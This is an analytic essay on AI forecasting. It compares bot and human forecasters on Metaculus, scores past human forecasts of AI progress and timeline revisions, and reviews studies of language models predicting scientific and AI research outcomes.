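A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it. A score of −1.25 means they gave it almost 99%. Wilson (2026) published the spring results in September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The summer gap was even smaller, at −0.26, but Wilson found that the change since spring was not statistically significant.

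These results don't show a steady yearly rate of improvement. The bots' score was no better in the first half of 2025 than in 2024, even though companies had released better models, but the intervals are so wide that the bots could have improved or declined. Nearly all the measured gain came between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The spring interval is also less than half as wide as the previous one with a similar number of questions, so there were fewer questions on which either the bots or the Pros did far better than the other.

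Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the average scores were almost tied because many of the bots' wins were larger. This would happen if the Pros were more confident than the bots. Suppose the Pros give an event a 3% chance and the bots give it 8%. The Pros win by about 5 points if it doesn't happen and lose by 98 if it does. They would win most such questions, but the overall result would depend on how often the unlikely events occurred.

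Individual Pros still did better than individual bots in spring, when nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot. The ranking adds up each forecaster's scores, so missing questions usually lowers the total. The bot Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average score than six of the Pros but answered only 71 of the 99 questions. By summer, only four Pros ranked above every bot. The teams were almost level in spring even though the Pros were better individually, so combining forecasts must have helped the bots more. The Pros may have shared more of their errors because they could read one another's forecasts.

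FutureEval questions resolve within about four months, so they don't test whether bots would also match Pros a year ahead. The questions cover many subjects, from elections to petrol prices, so bots could match Pros on average but do worse on one subject, such as AI progress.

Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about 50 questions for the site's human users. According to Astral Codex Ten, people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. The site's forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, partway through that Cup, a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the Cups to exhibition matches. Luck matters a great deal over so few questions, and only two of the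 ten leading people from spring were in the top ten partway through summer. The fall tournament runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

### Will AI forecasters keep improving past the human level?

Progress on ForecastBench can't continue at its present rate for long. A system that matched the superforecasters' score of 0.081 and then lowered it by 0.016 a year would reach zero in about five years, which would require knowing every outcome in advance.

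The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect improvement in AI forecasting to slow at about the human level. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they argue that much of the error in forecasting comes from chance and that people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and use simple software.

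In terms of the expected Brier score, Kapoor and Narayanan claim that the best human teams' forecasts are already so close to each event's true probability that little error remains beyond what the event's own uncertainty causes.

However, the true chance depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose an event looks 50% likely to anyone who hasn't read a certain report. After reading it, a good forecaster would say 80% in half of such cases and 20% in the other half. The best possible expected score is 0.25 without the report and 0.16 with it. An AI system may therefore beat people through more thorough research, even if its judgment is no better. De Neufville describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. A human team could do the same, but would seldom spend the time.

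De Neufville also lists weaknesses that AI forecasters still have. They can't open some web pages that people can read, they sometimes misapply probability, and they can be too confident in their reasoning. If they match the best human forecasters despite these weaknesses, they must be doing other things better, and fixing the weaknesses should put them ahead. Some will be harder to fix than web access, which can be improved without improving the forecasters' judgment.

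Disagreement between equally good forecasters is another sign that neither has reached the limit. If one says 60% and the other 80%, they can't both be giving the true chance. Averaging two forecasts f and g gives an expected score that is better than the average of their separate scores by

(f − g)²/4.

For forecasts of 60% and 80%, that is an improvement of 0.01. People and bots disagree on many FutureEval questions, so combining their forecasts should beat the typical score of either. But the gain shrinks quickly as the forecasts get closer. If they typically differ by 10 percentage points, the gain is only 0.0025, which would barely improve on the superforecasters' score of 0.081.

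So far AI has matched the best human forecasters on general questions but hasn't clearly surpassed them, as one would expect from Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. AI's clearest lead is on dataset questions. Preseen's bot also beat every human entrant in a Metaculus tournament about financial markets. Neither result involves the kind of geopolitical forecasting Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind, but both show that human accuracy isn't a general limit on prediction.

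The small change in FutureEval between spring and summer 2026 could mean that progress is slowing at the human level, or that progress is steady but the test had too few questions to detect it. If the teams' scores vary as much from question to question as they did in spring, measuring a lead to within 2 points either way would take about 320 shared questions. Metaculus asks about 100 a season, so confirming a 2-point lead could take three or four seasons.

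## How well have people forecast AI progress?

People have forecast AI progress badly, which makes matching the best human forecasters less useful on this subject. Since 2022, superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders have all made forecasts about it specific enough to score. Most were too low, but some groups did much better than others.

### A tournament in 2022

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists entered the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved. Three of them were about AI's best scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). Another was about when AI would win gold at the International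 Mathematical Olympiad, a level it reached in July 2025.

| Chance given to what happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Bad luck is unlikely to explain the superforecasters' numbers. If their probabilities were right and the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000. The results weren't independent, since the same better models produced all of them. But however closely they were linked, the chance of all four couldn't exceed 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. For the experts, the same two calculations give 1 in 500 and 8.6%, so bad luck is a slightly more plausible explanation.

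The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts' greater optimism made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

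Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts probably beat the first rule but not the second. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, so these results don't justify predicting "no change" for AI.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying its continuing panel, LEAP, in the summer of 2025. The panel has 339 experts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and the institute also recruited 60 superforecasters. They mostly forecast far less progress than company leaders who warned of imminent superintelligence, but AI has already exceeded several of their forecasts.

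Benjamin Todd joined the panel that August. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares his own and other people's forecasts with events up to October 2026. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel did. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

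The panel did no better on programming. In late 2025 it forecast scores on the hard section of the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%. The two figures may differ because the benchmark's problems change over time.

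Either figure is well above the forecast for 2026, but the test gives only a rough estimate. A reader noted under the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

Another LEAP question was about METR's time horizon at a success rate of 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

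A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is one doubling about every seven months, the pace before 2024. At the newer pace of one doubling every three and a half months, the record would reach nearly eight hours by the end of 2026. The experts' longer-range forecast was even slower, with a median date of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon. Superforecasters gave 2028. Even the old pace would reach eight hours by about September 2027.

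Revenue also rose faster than expected. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. They were right that output and employment across the economy wouldn't show large effects by now.

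Scoring forecasts before their deadlines may make the panel look more biased than it is. If a quantity only goes up, a forecast is clearly too low once the quantity passes it, but nobody can be sure a forecast is too high until the deadline. Todd's forecast that the leading AI companies would have revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but it couldn't be counted as a miss in October.

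Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects another 2 points every six months would forecast 10% two years after the 2% score, but if the score keeps doubling, it reaches 32% by then. Todd writes that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

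### The researchers' forecast for mathematics

Measured in years, AI researchers made the largest error. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after the survey, and two months later the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was found with Claude. By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

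The researchers' estimated date had been moving in the wrong direction. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the 2023 survey's estimate for the same kind of problem was 27 years, or about 2050. The two surveys had different participants, so the four-year difference may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

A forecast with a median of 2054 still leaves some chance of a solution by 2026. Someone who thought the chance was the same every year, and gave 50% by 2054, would have given about 4% to a solution within 21 months. If a survey asks about many milestones, one should arrive that early now and then. Long-range forecasts also have the same scoring problem as LEAP's, because by 2026 a forecast for the 2050s can only have been proved too late.

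Other forecasters did little better on nearer dates. Todd gave a 7% chance of a Millennium solution by December 2027, close to the LEAP experts' median of 10%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035, though that question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

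Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like these may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that changing the wording of a question substantially changes the dates people give. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* checked whether optimists were overrepresented in the 2023 survey and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Too many optimists would also have made the dates too early, so this can't explain why the forecast for mathematics was too late.

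### Forecasts that were about right, or too high

The group with the best record expected fast progress from the start. Around the beginning of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked readers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

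| Forecast for the end of 2025 | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
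| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The group's benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right twice, too low twice and too high once. For FrontierMath, the group forecast a score for the end of 2025 that most of the LEAP panel, asked months later, didn't expect even by the end of 2026. So accurate forecasts were possible with what people knew at the time. But participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so a belief in short timelines doesn't by itself explain the group's success.

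The group's revenue forecast was only about half the real figure, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The companies' revenue was actually about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Tripling that would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, closing less than a quarter of the gap. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold, when many participants expected two- to threefold growth.

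Participants also underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear dangers from medium to high. They put it at 30%, and it happened. They overestimated public concern, which barely rose. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had better data on benchmarks than on AI's effects in the world.

AI progress has been slower than in the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which described month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superhuman during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, events that the scenario placed at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would come after 32 months, in December 2027. With more data, they later raised their estimate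 to 75%.

The 65% average combines widely varying results. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI's revenue would reach $18 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. For someone worried about AI speeding up its own development, the most important number in the scenario was AI's effect on the speed of AI research, which Second Thoughts said was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted.

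*AI 2027* described faster progress than its authors' median forecasts, although they considered 2027 the most likely single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says readers could think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, in which progress is faster than in four out of five possible futures. Progress at 65–90% of the scenario's pace is therefore about what its authors should have expected, and doesn't really make it a failed forecast.

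Company leaders' forecasts were also too early, though Todd thinks only slightly. He estimates that things they said would happen in six months took 6 to 18 months. The dates for their boldest forecasts haven't arrived yet. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gave that about a 6% chance under its own definition of "powerful".

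### Will AI progress become three times as fast?

Forecasting whether AI will speed up its own development is harder than forecasting a benchmark score, because there is no earlier case to learn from. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight experts with experience of forecasting AI. They asked how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

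The question measures progress in "effective compute", which counts gains from both computing power and better algorithms. If a developer doubles its compute and its new algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress counts as three times as fast if effective compute grows by as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

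The last two-year period that qualifies is 2027–2028. METR has since found that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed. If progress everywhere were that fast at the start of 2027 and then sped up steadily, it would have to reach four times the old rate by the end of 2028 to average three times that rate over the two years. But METR compared Anthropic with Anthropic's own record since March 2024, when progress was already faster than in the pilot's baseline years. On Epoch AI's capability index, the 2024 speed-up was about 90%, and two increases of that size would make progress 3.6 times as fast. Nobody has measured either speed-up in effective compute, so a threefold acceleration is much easier to imagine now than it was in 2025, but it isn't established.

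The pilot also examined how evidence would change the forecasts. On the assumption that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. Such a result would resolve most of their disagreement about the acceleration, but not about what would follow. Superforecasters put each of four extreme social outcomes, such as global energy use halving or doubling in a year, below 0.5%, while the experts put each above 18%. METR treats all these numbers as suggestive because the pilot had only 18 participants.

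### How forecasters have changed their dates

Forecasts of when AI will match people at almost everything won't resolve for some time, but forecasters keep revising them. VentureBeat reports that AI researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a larger change on Metaculus, where the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

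The most detailed history is the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). It lists the median dates that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland gave for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. Some of the early dates were reconstructed from other forecasts. The last row applies a change of "about 1.5 years" that the project announced in April.

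| When they forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The project released a new forecasting model at the end of December 2025, and several newspapers reported that the project's founders had pushed back their forecast for dangerous AI. Since *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years, less than the headlines implied. Journalists had compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median falls after its most likely year, so this comparison exaggerated the change.

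Three months later, the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covers an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Two of Kokotajlo's changes account for most of his revision. He now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that an Automated Coder needed a horizon of one year instead of three. April 2026 to late 2029 is about 43 months. Faster doubling shortens that to 31. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about 6 more months, leaving 25 months and a date of May 2028. The project's model is more complicated than this, but the arithmetic shows that a modest change in an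 estimated rate can move a date by more than a year.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates only slightly earlier in August but felt more confident in them. They lost that confidence after METR's report on Anthropic. If overall progress had doubled, and would have been 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, then AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. In Kokotajlo's version of the August model, which was the most aggressive, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

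On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace a company's best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Before the report, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They estimated that AI's contribution to research was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*, on the measure where Second Thoughts had found the scenario furthest behind.

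One of their methods kept the August model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining futures had a median date of February 2027. Also requiring that AI's contribution had been only 1.2 times in May moved the date later, because a typical remaining future had grown faster than that. This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but it relies on the most extreme outputs of a model that had just been wrong. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

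Sentinel, a forecasting group, also moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

LEAP's panel had changed its views much less by its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, which preceded METR's report. In the summer of 2025, the panel had rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" like electricity. Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the average rating had risen by 0.20 levels among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. 15% of participants had raised their rating by more than one level, and 11% had lowered it by more than one.

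The panel's AGI dates are also far later than the AI Futures Project's. Asked when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, assuming that they agree before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100. Including the 20% chance that they won't moves the experts' median to roughly 2057.

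LEAP's questions about what its panel will think are easy to misread. In an earlier survey, experts predicted on average that 23% of panellists would choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the closest match to the world in 2030. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism, according to *Introducing LEAP*.

### Should revisions be predictable?

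A forecaster who always moves in the same direction is probably making a mistake. If you expect to give an event a higher probability next month, you already have a reason to give it a higher probability today. In symbols,

today's probability = average of the probabilities you expect to give later.

Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance and is waiting for a new AI model that is equally likely to be impressive or disappointing. If an impressive model would raise the forecast to 50%, a disappointing one must lower it to 10%. If a disappointing model would lower it only to 20%, the forecast should already be 35%, the average of the two outcomes. A good forecaster may still change their mind by a lot, but the change they expect in advance should average zero.

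Upward and downward revisions need not be equally common. A forecaster might make nine small downward revisions for every large upward one, as when an unlikely event keeps failing to happen and then does.

The rule applies to probabilities, not to median dates. Suppose someone thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, and their median arrival date is ten years away. After each year without AGI, the median is still ten years away, so the date moves one year later. A good forecaster's median date can therefore drift later predictably. A steady drift towards earlier dates is more suspicious, because it happens despite this effect.

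The same caution applies to the AI Futures Project's history. Leaving out the small changes of August 2026, Kokotajlo's AGI date moved earlier four times, later four times and then earlier twice. It reversed direction only twice in nine opportunities, and a fair coin would produce two or fewer reversals about 9% of the time. This hints that he tends to adjust too little at first and then keep moving in the same direction, but some of the moves are only a few months and could be one change reported in stages. Lifland's dates also moved in long runs, but his record adds little because the two work together and see the same evidence.

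Even large revisions can be reasonable. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August post puts Kokotajlo's chance of AI surpassing top experts by the end of 2027 at 23%, down from 25%. Suppose he raised it in November to 65%, the top of the project's range. A good forecaster could make a jump this large in up to about 35% of cases (0.23/0.65). If forecasts of 23% rose to a well-calibrated 65% more often than that, the events would happen more than 23% of the time, so the original forecasts would have been too low.

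In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the November revisions were predictable. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months, and he tells those who waited for METR, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." This is a fair criticism of anyone who expected METR to confirm the companies' accounts. But a forecaster who only partly trusted those accounts had good reason to update when outsiders checked them, and would have updated in the other direction if the check had failed. Mowshowitz also thinks that some people are now overreacting, and he gives a little under 50% odds to AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027.

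The same reasoning supports forecasts that fall between an old trend and a new one. If a forecaster can't tell whether a speed-up will last, a forecast in the middle is sensible, and the next revision could go either way. But it would be a mistake to keep underestimating each new speed-up after seeing several. In July 2022 Lifland wrote that he and the forecasting crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU. That year's tournament forecasts for the same two benchmarks later proved too low. Many forecasters then missed the faster trend that began in 2024 and the further acceleration of 2026.

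Those are three surprises, however many people and questions were involved. If every forecaster predicts earlier dates after one report, that is still a single test of whether forecasters as a group are biased. Even if each direction were equally likely, three surprises would all go the same way one time in four. It would take six to bring that chance below 5%.

The forecasts that have resolved show that superforecasters and many experts expected too little of AI, but they don't show that today's forecast dates are still too late. By December 2022, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2070 to 2027. Anyone who expected that pattern to continue would have forecast an even earlier date, but over the next three years he moved his median later, to the end of 2030.

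## Can AI systems forecast fast AI progress better than people do?

An AI forecaster could avoid some of the mistakes people have made in forecasting AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that AI Digest's readers underestimated the 2025 score on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, partly because some of them knew the benchmark was hard but didn't extend the trend in its past scores. An AI forecaster can look up those scores and extend the trend in seconds. However, no published live comparison of AI and human forecasters appears to cover AI progress alone, so the evidence comes from related tasks, such as predicting the results of AI experiments.

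### Where AI forecasters assume slow change

In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus advises them to favour the status quo. It has changed this prompt little since 2024, although AI progress has sped up since then.

For a growing quantity, "status quo" can mean either the current value or the current growth rate. Suppose the record on METR's time horizon is 3.1 hours, and the question is whether it will pass 5 hours within four months. The answer is no if the record stays at 3.1 hours, but yes if it keeps doubling every three and a half months, because it will then reach 6.8 hours. The prompt's wording for the status quo outcome, "if nothing changed", could easily lead a model to assume that the record stays where it is.

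It is unclear how much this wording matters. Metaculus reports that prompt choice has less effect on stronger models, and the makers of other bots write their own prompts. Anyone who suspects that the sentence causes a problem can delete it.

Other assumptions of slow change are harder to spot. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance of halving respiratory infections by 2040, and cited 50 years of failed vaccine research as part of its reasoning. Its explanation, reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, called the goal an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". A forecast for 2040 should also include the chance that AI does speed up medical research, but the system didn't state how likely that was.

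Base rates and training examples from slower years have the same weakness. Developers who train a forecaster on past questions can use only those that have resolved, so training it to forecast further ahead requires older examples. In December 2026, the newest one-year questions with known answers date from December 2025, and the newest three-year questions date from 2023, before the 2024 acceleration. Training on questions that resolve quickly avoids this problem, but may not teach the system much about how change builds up over several years.

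### Knowledge that goes out of date

A language model's knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as its training data end. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) measured this effect in *Are LLMs Prescient?* with a benchmark called Daily Oracle. Their software picked six news articles for each day, and a language model turned those that reported new events into true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. One question was whether a committee of the US House of Representatives would vote unanimously for a bill that could ban TikTok. The software discarded questions that were too obvious or that people could have answered before the article appeared. Eight models answered the remaining 31,510 questions, which covered events from 2020 to 2024, without searching for information.

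Average accuracy on the true-or-false questions fell from 64.7% at the start of the period to 50.7% at the end, about the same as guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%. Dai and colleagues describe these drops of 14 and 7 percentage points as declines of 21.5% and 11.3%, measured relative to the starting accuracy.

These figures reflect both forecasting and memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ran to April 2024, so it could have read about the events in most of its questions. Dai and colleagues also counted refusals to answer as errors, which helped push two models below 50% on true-or-false questions. GPT-4's results before and after its April 2023 cut-off better separate forecasting from memory. Its multiple-choice accuracy fell by about 4% per year before the cut-off and 19% per year after it. But the pattern didn't hold for true-or-false questions,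 where accuracy fell more slowly after the cut-off than before.

Search recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Dai and colleagues gave models up to five news articles for each question, published before the event. More recent articles generally helped, but accuracy still fell over the years. Most models declined slightly even when given the article containing the answer. The researchers conclude that outdated knowledge also makes a model worse at using new information. They tested models from 2024 or earlier with a basic keyword search. Today's AI forecasters run many searches for each question and probably lose less accuracy.

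A model's outdated knowledge does more harm when events speed up. If someone uses a model nine months after its training data end, METR's time horizon will have grown about sixfold at the newer pace, compared with 2.4-fold when it doubled every seven months. Searching for the latest figure corrects the number, but the model also has to update everything it would infer from the old one, such as which jobs AI can do.

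### Forecasts about AI and science

Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament included questions about AI. One was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May 2026, and it was. Forecasting the answer depends more on understanding a government and a company than on knowing what AI models will be able to do.

Metaculus published the results by question format instead of by subject. The bot team did slightly worse than the Pros on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and slightly better on numerical ones (+3.5). A separate score for AI questions would be very uncertain anyway. If ten of the 99 shared questions had been about AI, and scores had varied as much as they did overall, the margin of error would have been about 13 points either way. That is as large as some of the Pros' clear wins over the bots in earlier seasons.

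Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, scored technology questions separately, though their category also includes phones and software companies. They gave four models 25 technology questions from the first seven months of 2025, first without news and then with up to ten news extracts.

| Correct answers out of 25 | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17 | 13 |
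| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 17 |

News made three of the four models less accurate on technology questions but all four more accurate on finance questions. There were so few questions that this difference could be due to chance, but some individual mistakes show how news can mislead a model. Without news, one model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, but it changed its answer after reading headlines that called a rise likely. AI forecasters can therefore also expect change too soon, particularly when the news is full of speculation.

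Language models can judge the strength of existing AI systems fairly well. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) reports that when models estimated the benchmark results of named systems, they put 77–80% of pairs in the right order. Both the models and a simple statistical method that used only features of the systems' names did worse on newer systems, so outdated knowledge may not be the main cause. The test also covered only existing systems, whereas forecasting AI progress requires predicting future ones.

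Forecasting science more broadly is a closer comparison. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built questions from 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. For advances after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time about which of four methods had worked. But it was right only 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen by a given date, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

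The yes-or-no questions are unusually hard because some describe slightly altered versions of real findings. In an example about opioid painkillers, GPT-5.4 answered "no" to the real finding and "yes" to the altered one. The low score therefore partly reflects how hard it is to guess a paper's details in advance, which isn't required to forecast whether AI will pass some benchmark score.

The models also expected advances too late, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4 and 12.6 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5. People have made the same kind of error about AI, but this test exaggerates the models' error because it includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose an advance is equally likely to come at any time in the next five years, so a sensible forecaster names a date two and a half years away. If a test includes only the advances that came in the first year, that forecaster's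 dates will all be at least a year and a half too late. Better scientific ability also didn't guarantee more accurate dates. LLaMA 3.3 was the worst of the six models at picking the method, but its dates had the smallest average error, at 4.9 months.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can anticipate what researchers will work on. It had six models write research proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models fell well short of human researchers, both in the papers they cited and in the ideas they proposed. A proposal that nobody pursued could still have been good, so the study is stronger evidence about predicting researchers' choices than about predicting results.

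### Predicting the results of AI experiments

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compares a model directly with people. The researchers took pairs of ideas from AI papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. Each test pair included at least one idea from after the model's training data ended.

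The system chose correctly on 29 of 45 pairs about language processing (64.4%). Groups of five experts, deciding by majority vote, chose correctly on 22 (48.9%), no better than chance. Luck could explain some of the gap, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair. Using the best expert on each topic raised the human score to 60%, but Wen and colleagues could identify those experts only afterwards.

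Without the extra training, leading models did no better than guessing. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found a similar benefit in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, where a small fine-tuned model picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5. Their main test used ideas from the same years as the training examples, so it doesn't show how long the training stays useful. If AI research changes quickly, a model trained on past papers may only learn which ideas used to work.

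In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how much a change to a machine-learning program would affect its score, as well as in which direction. Three models proposed and made 288 such changes, about half meant to raise the score and half to lower it. Five models then predicted each new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning that the predictions and outcomes shared about half their variation.

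For the largest changes, every model predicted a smaller change than the one that occurred. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes, which resembles the error that people make about AI. But an unbiased forecaster would show the same pattern, because large changes happen partly for reasons nobody could foresee.

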